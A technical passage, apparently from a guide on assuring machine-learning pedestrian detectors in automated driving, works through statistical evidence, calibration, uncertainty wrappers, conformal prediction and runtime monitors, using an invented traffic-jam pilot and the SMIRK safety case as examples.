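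The answer depends on the rule for combining the doubts. Herd and Burton use *trust discounting*. If t is the belief that the underlying data can be trusted, the new belief is t × b, the new disbelief is t × d, and the remainder is uncertainty. With the same figures and a trust of 0.995 in representativeness, this rule gives an expected recall of 99.0% and a lower bound of about 97.2%, so the component also misses its target under this rule. The uncertainty is now about 0.01, the same as after a test with only 200 cases. The other 39,800 cases barely reduce it, because most of it comes from doubt about the data.

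In Herd and Burton's example, a network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Sample size alone gives a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%. When they also allowed for errors in the network's confidence values, the lower end fell to 94%. They then varied how much of the specified conditions the dataset covered. The lower end was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage. Herd and Burton say that further studies have to establish how well these intervals match the real statistical uncertainty, so the numbers are more useful for finding the weakest evidence than for predicting recall on the road.

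The pilot's limit is so strict that the choice of base rate can determine whether the detector passes. With a base rate of a = 0.5, half of the uncertainty counts as misses. If the engineers trust their data at 99.5%, at least 0.005 of uncertainty remains, so the expected miss rate is at least 2.5 in 1,000, even if the detector misses no one in a million encounters. To meet the limit, they would need a trust of at least 99.6% or a justification for a lower base rate. An assessor should ask how the engineers chose the trust value and the base rate, since a small change to either can make the detector pass.

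#### How good the labels have to be

Label errors can be more frequent than the misses engineers want to measure. If 3 labels in 1,000 are wrong, as in the example above, a test cannot show on its own that a detector misses no more than 2 in 1,000. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) therefore includes the probability of a wrong label in the estimated failure rate. The usual alternative is to improve the data as far as is reasonably practicable and then ignore the remaining errors. Practitioners indicated in discussions that data good enough to justify ignoring them would be far too expensive in most real settings.

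Labels can also make a model look worse than it is. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) cites a medical study in which three retinal specialists labelled images. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with an adjudicated verdict, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

Staging the encounters removes most of this problem for the pilot, because the engineers know where they put the dummy. But it increases the doubt about whether the encounters represent real ones, since a dummy on a rail does not move like a person climbing out of a car.

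### One recall for all conditions

The binomial model gives the detector the same failure rate in all weather. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) called for new reliability models for trained components. In August 2026, Herd and colleagues reported tests of one such model, CUBICS, which expresses the guarantee for each situation as an opinion.

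The first test of the method used simulated outcomes, with a known failure rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. It began with almost complete uncertainty about these rates and ran for 5,000 cycles. The estimates converged towards the true rates, and the distributions stayed wide for rare situations. This confirms the method only for data that satisfy its assumptions, since the simulation held each failure rate constant and always identified the situation correctly.

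For the second test, Herd and colleagues trained a real object detector, the neural network YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They evaluated it on the collection's 10,000 validation images, grouped by conditions such as weather and time of day. Each person in an image counted as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
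|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, by day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, at night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 is close to the recall on clear days but far above the recall in fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found 5 of 22 people, or 23%. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected recall in these conditions is 25%. The sample is small, but the corresponding Beta distribution puts the recall between about 10% and 44%, so even the upper end is far below the pooled value. These figures are not comparable with the pilot's limit, because they refer to single images and give a distant, mostly hidden person the same weight as one standing in front of the car.

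When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one weighted opinion, the expected recall stayed at 0.653, but the uncertainty rose from 0.00008 to 0.0017, about 21 times the pooled value. For bicycles, trucks and cars, the factor was between 15 and 25. The increase comes from situations with few data and from doubt about how often each situation occurs. The expected recall stayed the same because the weights come from the same images. If fog is more common on the pilot's motorways than in BDD100K, both the pooled and the weighted recall are too high.

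The separate opinions also help developers decide what to do next. They need a better model where recall is low with little uncertainty, and more tests where recall is adequate but highly uncertain. Herd and colleagues put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group and recommend collecting more data or restricting use. But recall there is 25%, which is hardly adequate, so the developers should probably start improving the model without waiting for more data.

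#### When the weather label is wrong

Sorting by situation works only if the situation is known. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving between 0% and 50% of the clear-day results into two harder situations. In snow at night, where they had plenty of data, the expected recall rose moderately. In fog at dawn, even a small share of misplaced results had a visible effect. They conclude that such errors blur the differences between situations but do not produce falsely precise results, because uncertainty remains higher than on clear days and increases as more results are misplaced.

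The paper's own formula contradicts the second part of that conclusion. Mislabelling 1% of the clear-day results as foggy can make fog, the most dangerous situation, look both safer and better tested. It adds about 28 people found and 15 missed to the results for fog, which raises the expected recall there from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. The uncertainty has to fall because u depends only on the number of results, not on whether they belong there.

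CUBICS can cause this error even without a wrong label. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each result between the possible situations according to the probabilities the car assigns them. If the car assigns 80% to one situation and 20% to another, a miss counts as 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A car that assigns a 1% probability of fog to every clear day would have 1% of its clear-day successes counted as successes in fog. To prevent this, the engineers could count only results from images whose weather someone has checked, at least for rare situations.

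#### Sparse data and finer divisions

Two further tests concern small samples. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the expected recall from 0.22 to 0.28 in fog at dawn, but only from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days. There was only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Ordinary recall for this case is 0%, while CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which shows more clearly that almost nothing is known about the detector's performance in these conditions.

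Dividing situations more finely would reveal more weaknesses, such as failures to detect people in dark clothing at night, but each situation needs its own data. If the pilot's engineers wanted 1,497 encounters without a miss in each of eight situations, they would have to stage about 12,000. For the 1,728 combinations of conditions in the stop-sign example, they would need about 2.6 million. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging the situations in a hierarchy so that related ones can share evidence. They also note that CUBICS never discounts old results, although the detector's performance may drift, and that it cannot account for situations nobody has thought of.

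### The mix of conditions on the road

To combine separate failure rates into one figure, engineers need the *operational profile*, which is how often each condition occurs in use. For the pilot, this means how often the vehicle encounters people in each condition, which can differ from how many hours it drives in that condition. Even if the invented detector's miss rates were known for certain to be 1 in 1,000 by day and 10 in 1,000 by night, it would meet the limit only if at most one encounter in nine happened at night.

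The share of real encounters that happen at night is very hard to measure. If the engineers had recordings of 100 real encounters, 10 of them at night, the true share could be between about 5% and 18%. The overall miss rate could then be between 1.4 and 2.6 in 1,000, so the engineers could not tell whether it was above or below the limit. At the assumed encounter rate, collecting those 100 recordings would take around 10 million hours of driving in traffic jams. More staged encounters would not help, because they measure the detector's performance, not how often real encounters happen at night.

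If the engineers require the detector to meet the limit in each situation separately, the mix of situations no longer matters, as long as the list of situations is complete. This detector would fail at night, so the team would have to improve it or restrict the pilot to daytime. Alternatively, they can assume a cautiously high share of night encounters and correct it with data gathered after release.

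The profile also has to include the times when the assumptions do not hold. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, extend the safety contract in this way:

**P(G) = P(A) × P(G, given A) + P(not A) × P(G, given not A)**

Suppose the pilot's assumptions hold in 995 of 1,000 encounters, and in those the detector misses 1 person in 1,000. In the other five, say with salt on the windscreen, it misses half. The overall rate is 0.995 + 2.5, or about 3.5 misses in 1,000 encounters. Most of these misses occur under conditions the tests never covered. Even if the detector missed no one when the assumptions held, 2.5 misses would remain, so the team has to make encounters outside the assumptions rarer or have the car recognise them.

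### Errors that a larger test does not remove

#### Correlated results

The binomial model counts independent encounters, not frames. At ten frames per encounter, 1,500 frames come from only 150 people, and a test without a miss supports only "at most 20 in 1,000". Encounters can depend on one another as well. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that a test is worth as

**n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

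where m is the number of encounters in each group and ρ the correlation within a group. Suppose the engineers stage 1,500 encounters on 15 nights, 100 each night, and the shared weather, lighting and dummies produce a correlation of 0.1. The test is then worth about 138 independent encounters. Even if they staged a million encounters on those 15 nights, the figure would never exceed 150. More nights, places and dummies would raise it.

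The same caution applies to road data. Herd and Heinemann divide a drive into successive windows and assume that the windows are independent, but two windows from the same rainy drive probably are not.

#### Tuning on the test set

Developers who test a detector, improve it and test it again on the same recordings gradually fit it to those recordings. Choosing among versions by their test results has a similar effect. A detector that misses 3 people in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of getting through 1,497 encounters without a miss. If a team tests 20 versions with this miss rate, and their results are independent, there is about a 20% chance that at least one has no misses, even though it is no better than the others.

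New data remove this error if the developers have not seen them. The team can keep a sealed test set for the final version, but it needs another set if that version fails. Staging another 1,500 encounters is expensive, so the team will be under pressure to reuse the old recordings. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the team has run on the final test set.

#### Simulation that does not transfer

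The engineers could easily run 100,000 simulated encounters. If the detector misses nobody, the binomial model gives an upper limit of 0.03 misses in 1,000 encounters, but this limit applies only to simulated people in simulated rain. More runs would lower the limit but provide no evidence of how the detector performs on real roads.

The engineers can check the simulator by reproducing real encounters in it and comparing the results. If the detector gives the same result in all of 300 pairs, the real and simulated results could still differ in up to 1% of encounters, which is five times the pilot's limit. To show that they differ in no more than 2 in 1,000, the engineers would need about 1,500 pairs, which requires as many real encounters as the direct test. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. If the detector misses a simulated person wrapped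 in a blanket, the engineers can put a dummy in a blanket on the track and check whether the detector also misses it with the real camera.

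## Estimating the reliability of each single output

The pilot's detector reports a person late or not at all in 1.9 of 1,000 encounters, but that figure averages over clear afternoons and wet nights. While driving, the car needs an estimate of how reliable each output is, so that it can slow down or rely more on another sensor when an output is doubtful. Engineers can make this estimate by correcting the network's own confidence score, comparing the outputs of several networks, grouping cases by conditions such as rain or blur, or deriving a margin of error from past mistakes.

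### Correcting the network's own score

A detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, computed by applying the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the network's raw output z. A score of 0.95 ought to mean that 95 of 100 such boxes contain a person, but often fewer do. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which drives its scores towards 0 and 1. It then gives equally extreme scores on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

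*Calibration* corrects the scores with the help of labelled images that the developers did not use for training. Two simple formulas are common:

**Temperature scaling: p = σ(z / T)**

**Platt scaling: p = σ(a × z + b)**

Developers choose T, or a and b, so that the corrected scores fit the labels as well as possible. A box with z = 3 has a raw score of 0.95, and with T = 2 the corrected score is 0.82. Calibration makes the scores more accurate but keeps the boxes in the same order, so the detector does not find any more people.

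Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, tried both formulas on a detector that combines camera and lidar (laser scanner) data. They calibrated it on 30% of the validation images of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested it on the rest. The calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct boxes, fell from 11.6 to 1.6 with temperature scaling and to 1.0 with Platt scaling. Detection accuracy did not change. Calibrating the stated uncertainty of each box's orientation helped less, reducing its calibration error from 7.3 to 6.7.

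A calibrated score is still right only on average over the calibration images. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, fitted a model that estimates the probability that a detected box is real. On new images from the dataset used for fitting, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In real fog from another dataset, the model underestimated the chance that some boxes were real objects. Of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9%, 17% were real.

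A detector also scores only the boxes it produces, so correcting the scores cannot help when a person has no box. Even when Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, the detector produced no matching box for 11–18% of the objects.

### Ensembles, dropout and learned error margins

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The more their outputs differ, the less the car should rely on them. If five networks each give a figure at the roadside a score of 0.6, the image is probably ambiguous. If the scores are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is also 0.6, but the networks have learned different things about such figures, which suggests that the training data contained too few examples of them.

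*Dropout sampling* achieves something similar with one network. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. If it stays on while the vehicle is driving, running the same image through the network several times gives varying outputs, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate.

Neither method guarantees that the spread matches the actual error. Networks trained on the same images can miss the same things, so five networks may all overlook the person wrapped in a blanket. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which developers wanted intervals that contained the true box 90% of the time. Intervals from an ensemble contained it only 21% of the time, compared with 88% for conformal prediction, a method explained below.

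Getting extra answers also takes a lot of computation, because each one needs another run. The detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues installed in a test car takes 24.4 milliseconds per run on a powerful graphics card. At that speed, ten dropout runs in succession would take 244 milliseconds, while the pilot's camera delivers a new frame every 50 milliseconds.

That test car avoids the extra runs because its network learns to state its own margin of error. For each coordinate of a box, the developers minimise

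**½ × (error² / σ² + ln σ²)**

where σ here is the margin that the network states. If the actual error is 2, this penalty is 2.0 for a stated margin of 1, about 1.2 for a margin of 2 and about 1.5 for a margin of 4. It is lowest when the stated margin equals the error, so the network gains nothing by exaggerating or understating it. The test car used only lidar, and the experiment in the car showed that the method runs fast enough, not how accurate the margins were in traffic.

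More elaborate methods do not always give better estimates. A student project described in netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025) compared four methods for object detection on six datasets, and the simplest did best.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), proposed the *uncertainty wrapper* in 2019. It ignores the network's own score and estimates the probability of an error from the circumstances. Developers build one in four steps:

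1. They define the failure, for example "the network assigns the wrong class to a traffic sign".
2. They choose factors that the car can measure, such as rain, darkness or motion blur.
3. They train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors, which sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates.
4. They count the errors in each group on separate calibration data and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate.

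While the car is driving, one part of the wrapper uses the questions to find the group that applies and attaches that group's bound to the output. A second part checks whether the car is within the intended conditions, for example by comparing its GPS position with the permitted region.

#### A worked example with traffic signs

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built a wrapper for a network that classifies German traffic signs. They used 1,307 series of images, each taken as a car approached a sign, and added nine kinds of disturbance, including haze, a dirty lens and backlight, in combinations based on historical weather data and real street locations. Every group had to contain at least 200 calibration images, and the bounds had to hold with 99.9% confidence.

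A group's size limits how low its bound can be. With 200 images and no errors, the bound is 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or 3.4%. The lowest bound in the experiment was 0.72%, which requires about 960 images even with no errors. To support the pilot's limit of 2 in 1,000 for one group at this confidence level, the engineers would need 3,451 encounters without a miss.

The best wrapper in the experiment also combines successive frames. The network classifies each frame, and the most frequent class so far becomes the output. This reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average over ten frames, and to 3.69% at the tenth frame. The wrapper's decision tree then also uses features of the series. The two most useful were the share of frames that agree with the output class and the sum of those frames' certainties. If nine of ten frames agree and each of the nine has an uncertainty of 3%, the share is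 0.9 and the sum is 9 × 0.97 = 8.73.

A simpler way to pool the estimates is to multiply the frames' uncertainties. Two frames at 10% each would then give 1%, and ten would give one in ten billion. In the experiment this product was badly overconfident, because dirt on the lens affects successive frames. The wrapper had the best *Brier score* (the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, 0 or 1), at 0.036 against 0.049 for the product. It assigned its lowest uncertainty bound, 0.72%, to 65.9% of the cases.

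That bound may still be too optimistic. The calibration images show only 392 series of signs, each in 28 artificial variations. If the calculation treated every image as an independent case, it overstated the evidence, since 392 independent cases without an error could not support a bound below 1.7%. The different weather in the variations adds some information, so the right figure is probably between the two bounds.

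#### Sharp boundaries

The groups have sharp boundaries, so a small change in the input can move a case into another group. If the pilot's tree separated light from heavy rain at 2.5 millimetres an hour, the estimate could jump back and forth while the rain hovered around that value. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) examined ways to soften the boundaries.

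For the pilot, a wrapper is useful because it doesn't need a bounding box. If the defined failure is "the detector overlooks a person who is there", the wrapper can indicate a higher risk on a wet night even when the detector reports nothing. But it only bounds how often the detector misses people in such conditions, and can't show whether anyone is on the road now.

Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the institute and the automotive engineering company IAV applied a wrapper to an existing component. According to the institute's *UncertAInty*, it is also involved in a project contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification for stating uncertainty in AI systems.

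### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a range instead of a single answer and guarantees how often the range contains the truth. It works with any trained model, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain, and makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Developers take n calibration cases, calculate the model's error in each and sort the errors by size. If the range may miss the truth with probability α, they pick the error with rank

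**k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up**

and call it q. The range for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. It is therefore no larger than q with probability at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

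#### A worked example with boxes

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) applies the method to boxes around road users. Its smallest dataset, KITTI, gave 1,589 detections, of which 1,271 (80%) were used for calibration. With α = 0.1, the rank is (1,271 + 1) × 0.9 = 1,144.8, rounded up to 1,145. If the 1,145th smallest error for the left edge were 12 pixels (an invented value) and the detector put that edge at pixel 400, the range would run from 388 to 412.

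A box has four edges, and each range may miss its edge 10% of the time. In the worst case these misses never coincide, so all four ranges are guaranteed to contain their edges only 60% of the time. The actual figure was 75%, because errors in the edges tend to occur together. To guarantee 90% for the whole box, the developers would have to set α to 0.025 for each edge and use the 1,241st smallest error.

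A fixed margin of 12 pixels is too wide for a clearly visible car and perhaps too narrow for a half-hidden pedestrian. Ries and colleagues therefore divided each error by the margin that the network had learned to predict, and multiplied q by the predicted margin for each new box. They compared fixed and scaled ranges over 100 random splits of each dataset. The overlap column gives the area shared by the true box and the box at the outer edge of the range, divided by their combined area.

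| Dataset | True box within range, fixed | True box within range, scaled | Overlap, fixed | Overlap, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA (unusual scenes) | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

The scaled ranges fit more tightly, and their coverage stayed well above the guaranteed 60%. For CODA, Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on BDD, so the scenes were unfamiliar to it, but the random splits meant that the calibration images also came from CODA. The result shows that conformal prediction can work with a detector in unfamiliar surroundings if developers recalibrate it there, but not that the ranges would hold on new roads with the old calibration.

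The same method can return a set of possible classes. On KITTI, the sets averaged 1.77 classes and contained the right one 99.85% of the time. If the pilot's set were "person or traffic cone", the car could treat the object as a person.

#### An average over calibration sets

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage of the predictor in the car will usually be between about 84% and 95%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa et al., 2025) proposes a guarantee for the individual predictor instead, which is closer to what an assessor needs.

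#### Limiting missed objects

Ranges around detected boxes say nothing about objects that the detector missed. A variant called *conformal risk control* can limit those misses, by setting the score above which the detector reports a box. Developers choose the highest threshold for which

**(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

where R is the average share of objects missed per calibration image. With 128 images of fog and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.4% of the objects during calibration. For the pilot's limit of 2 in 1,000 encounters, 499 calibration encounters without a miss would satisfy the formula. The binomial test needed 1,497, because it demands 95% confidence in one particular detector rather than a good average.

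Taylor and colleagues tested this with an off-the-shelf detector on photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog, and its miss rate in fog exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate at about 19% in each weather condition, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. In a second dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At 20 frames per second, 117 per image would be more than 2,000 false alarms per second.

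The car also needs weather information to select the right threshold, and the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from the camera image alone failed.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Whom it covers | Extra computing | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | None | All detected boxes, on average | Almost none | Scores can become wrong without warning |
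| Ensemble or dropout | None | No group, only a spread for each output | Several runs per image | Spread may grow, but need not |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Upper bound on the error rate, with stated confidence | Each group of similar situations | Small, but the car must measure the conditions | Bound fails if a factor outside the tree matters |
| Conformal prediction | Range contains the truth with a chosen probability | All cases on average, or each class or weather with separate calibration | Almost none | Guarantee lapses without exchangeability |

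*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods that offer guarantees. The wrapper gave the more reliable probability for a single answer, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of possible answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to the situation.

For the pilot, a guarantee for each situation is more useful than an average, which can hide poor performance at night. But each group needs enough data. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration cases per class, and some of their own classes had fewer.

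None of the guarantees holds under every change in conditions. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can signal to the car that a calibration may no longer apply, but they do not provide a new one.

### Linking the estimate to hazards

The factors in a wrapper are often the ones developers happen to think of. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead derives them from a hazard analysis. Its example is a self-parking car that could hit a pedestrian hidden behind an object. A fault tree traces this hazard back to conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed, for which the operational design domain sets limits.

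The fault tree is then converted into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes before it. Further nodes represent how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how much the detector's outputs vary under dropout, and how adequate the tests were. While driving, the car enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which recalculates the confidence in the detector. If the confidence falls, an assessor can follow the links to see why.

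The numbers are less convincing than the structure. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, and the demonstration, run in a simulator, did not compare the resulting confidence values with the detector's actual error rate.

The paper also shows limits on permitted driving conditions that software learned from simulated drives, and some of them look wrong. If the fog values are in metres of visibility, as the paper's list of units states, one rule for higher speeds in heavy rain permits driving when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres but not when it is better. Engineers would have to check every such rule before a car relied on it.

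### What the car does with a doubtful output

In the simplest approach, the car accepts outputs whose estimated error is below a threshold and treats the others as doubtful. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* lists possible responses to doubtful outputs, including driving more slowly, switching to a second channel with a less capable but proven algorithm, asking the driver to take over and performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

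Slower driving suits the pilot because it also gives the detector more time. At 40 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop. If a person is 40 metres away, that leaves 24 metres in which to detect them, or about 43 frames instead of ten. The extra frames help with misses that vary from frame to frame, but less with misses caused by dark clothing. Switching to radar may help with those if the radar doesn't fail in the same conditions.

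The estimate can also count towards the safety target. The stop-sign example in the same paper permits 2 unnoticed misses in 1,000 and reserves 0.5 of them for use outside the intended conditions, so the network may miss 1.5. If the car recognises 85 of about 200 misses in a test as doubtful, that is 42.5%, but only 30% can be counted at the example's very strict confidence level. The network may then miss 2.1 in 1,000. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, this falls to 1.1, so label errors can cancel the whole benefit.

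By the same logic, the pilot's detector with 3.7 misses in 1,000 could meet the limit of 2 if the car flagged at least 46% of the misses as doubtful and responded safely each time.

### The trade between errors and rejected outputs

That calculation counts the errors the car avoids but not the correct outputs it rejects. With the traffic-sign wrapper, about 56 of 1,000 pooled outputs are wrong. If the car accepts only the 659 with the lowest bound, at most about 5 of those are wrong. The car then avoids about 51 errors but also rejects about 290 correct outputs.

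A stricter uncertainty threshold avoids more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) points out that uncertainty and detection errors do not match perfectly, which makes a good threshold hard to choose.

The pilot processes 72,000 frames per hour. If it rejected only one in 10,000 and asked the driver to take over each time, it would ask about seven times an hour, and few drivers would keep using it. A single doubtful frame should therefore have no effect, and the car should slow only if the doubt persists over successive frames.

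Taylor and colleagues let developers set the trade directly. They choose a number λ, which is how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box is real with probability p, reporting it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ × p. The detector should therefore report the box if

**p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)**

The threshold is 50% with λ = 1 and 9.1% with λ = 10. The rule does not yet limit the share of missed objects, because the conformal step that would do so is still planned.

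The pilot's invented figures give a much higher λ of 250, because a missed reaction causes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 severe or fatal injuries on average and an unnecessary emergency stop causes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the engineers apply the rule to the decision to brake, the car should brake hard for anything with at least a 0.4% probability of being a person, and it could then easily exceed its limit on unnecessary emergency stops. The car could instead slow down gently at a probability of 0.4% and brake hard only if the probability rises as it gets closer.

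### Requirements that nobody wrote

None of these estimates reveals a missing requirement. The car would still hit the person who steps out between two lorries even if the detector reported them immediately, with a well-calibrated score of 0.99 and a narrow range for their position.

The estimates do not reveal a gap in the labelling guideline either. If the annotators left the mechanic under the van unlabelled, the wrapper and the conformal threshold count the detector's failure to detect him as correct.

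## Monitoring for conditions the model was not built for

The reliability estimates for each output hold only while road conditions resemble the data the estimates are based on. Engineers therefore add monitors, which raise an alarm when conditions change or an output looks implausible. They have to decide what to check, how many false alarms to accept and how early an alarm has to come.

### What a car can check

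An *unfamiliar-input detector*, often called an out-of-distribution detector, compares camera images with the training data. One common type uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on ordinary images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the *reconstruction error*, the difference between the original and rebuilt images, is large.

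Engineers can also measure distance in *feature space*, the space of numbers a network computes internally before it produces an output. Suppose one of these numbers averages 10 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 2. An image that gives 16 is three standard deviations from the average. A real network has hundreds of such numbers, and the calculation has to account for how they vary together.

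Both methods check one image at a time. A statistical comparison instead uses a batch of images, such as all frames from the last minute, and tests whether their brightness or colours are distributed as in the training data. It can reveal a gradual change, such as nightfall, but it reacts too slowly to a single strange object.

Domain monitors check whether the car is still within its operational design domain (ODD). For their self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance class rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour as light and rain of 7.7 millimetres an hour or more as heavy, and they divide fog into five grades by visibility. The car has to measure these quantities while driving. Speed is easy to measure, and a map gives the type of road. Visibility is harder because a car without a dedicated instrument has to estimate it from camera images, which fog degrades.

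Sensor-health monitors check for frozen images, missing frames or dirt on the lens. Plausibility monitors check the model's outputs. For example, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd suggest a limit on how fast a detected object can move from one frame to the next. A car can also compare its sensors. If the radar reports a solid object 40 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong.

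| Monitor | Doubt it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Performance on inputs unlike the training data | A person in dark clothing, if the training data contain many such people |
| Domain limits | Specification: do the stated conditions hold? | Any condition that nobody listed |
| Sensor health | Specification: do the sensors work as assumed? | A clear image that the detector misreads |
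| Plausibility over time | Performance | A person whom the detector never reported |
| Plausibility between sensors | Performance | A person whom both sensors miss |

A monitor can reveal a gap in the specification only if someone has written down an assumption that conditions on the road can violate. Once the pilot's engineers require the windscreen in front of the camera to be clear, a sensor-health monitor can check it for salt. But none of these monitors raises an alarm if a person steps out between two lorries 15 metres ahead, because the car is on a motorway in dry weather, the camera is clean, the image looks ordinary, and the detector and the radar agree.

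### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the trained component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

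SMIRK first uses radar to look for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. If there is one, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network reports one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check, for example, that the pedestrian is not flying. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

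In this arrangement, the autoencoder can prevent braking but never cause it. It therefore protects against *ghost braking*, in which the car brakes for something the network has misclassified as a person, but not against missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can control by braking, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking. Their argument would not work for the traffic-jam pilot, whose driver may be looking away.

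#### How the team built and tested the detector

The simulator offered eight human figures, and five geometric shapes stood for unfamiliar objects. The team kept the figures separate so that no figure used in training appeared in a test. The development data contained three adults in casual or business clothes and a cylinder. A separate group of engineers carried out the final verification with a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid.

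The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single object made too little difference to the reconstruction error. The team got the best results by cutting out the box around the detected object and stretching it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The cropped image counts as unfamiliar if its reconstruction error is above 0.004. The autoencoder could not reliably tell people from cylinders at distances under 10 metres, probably because few training images showed people so close, so the team switched it off at that range.

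#### What the autoencoder gained and what it cost

The table shows the verification results for the most relevant requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

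The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid, and without it SMIRK would have exceeded the limit on false reports. But within 80 metres it removed 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians along with 307 false reports, or about nine for every false report.

The last row of the table shows an inconsistency in the safety case. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Under the written limit, however, the network passes on its own but fails with its monitor. An assessor should check that the limits in the test results match those in the requirements.

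The road worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The ODD includes road workers, but nobody in the training data was dressed like one. The developers' test did not reveal the problem because it used two more adults in casual or business clothes. The autoencoder added only 20 misses in that test. The same weakness would be serious on a motorway, where a person on the carriageway may well be a breakdown mechanic or a police officer. In the pilot, an unfamiliar appearance should make the car slow down and must never cancel its braking.

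#### Tests of the whole system

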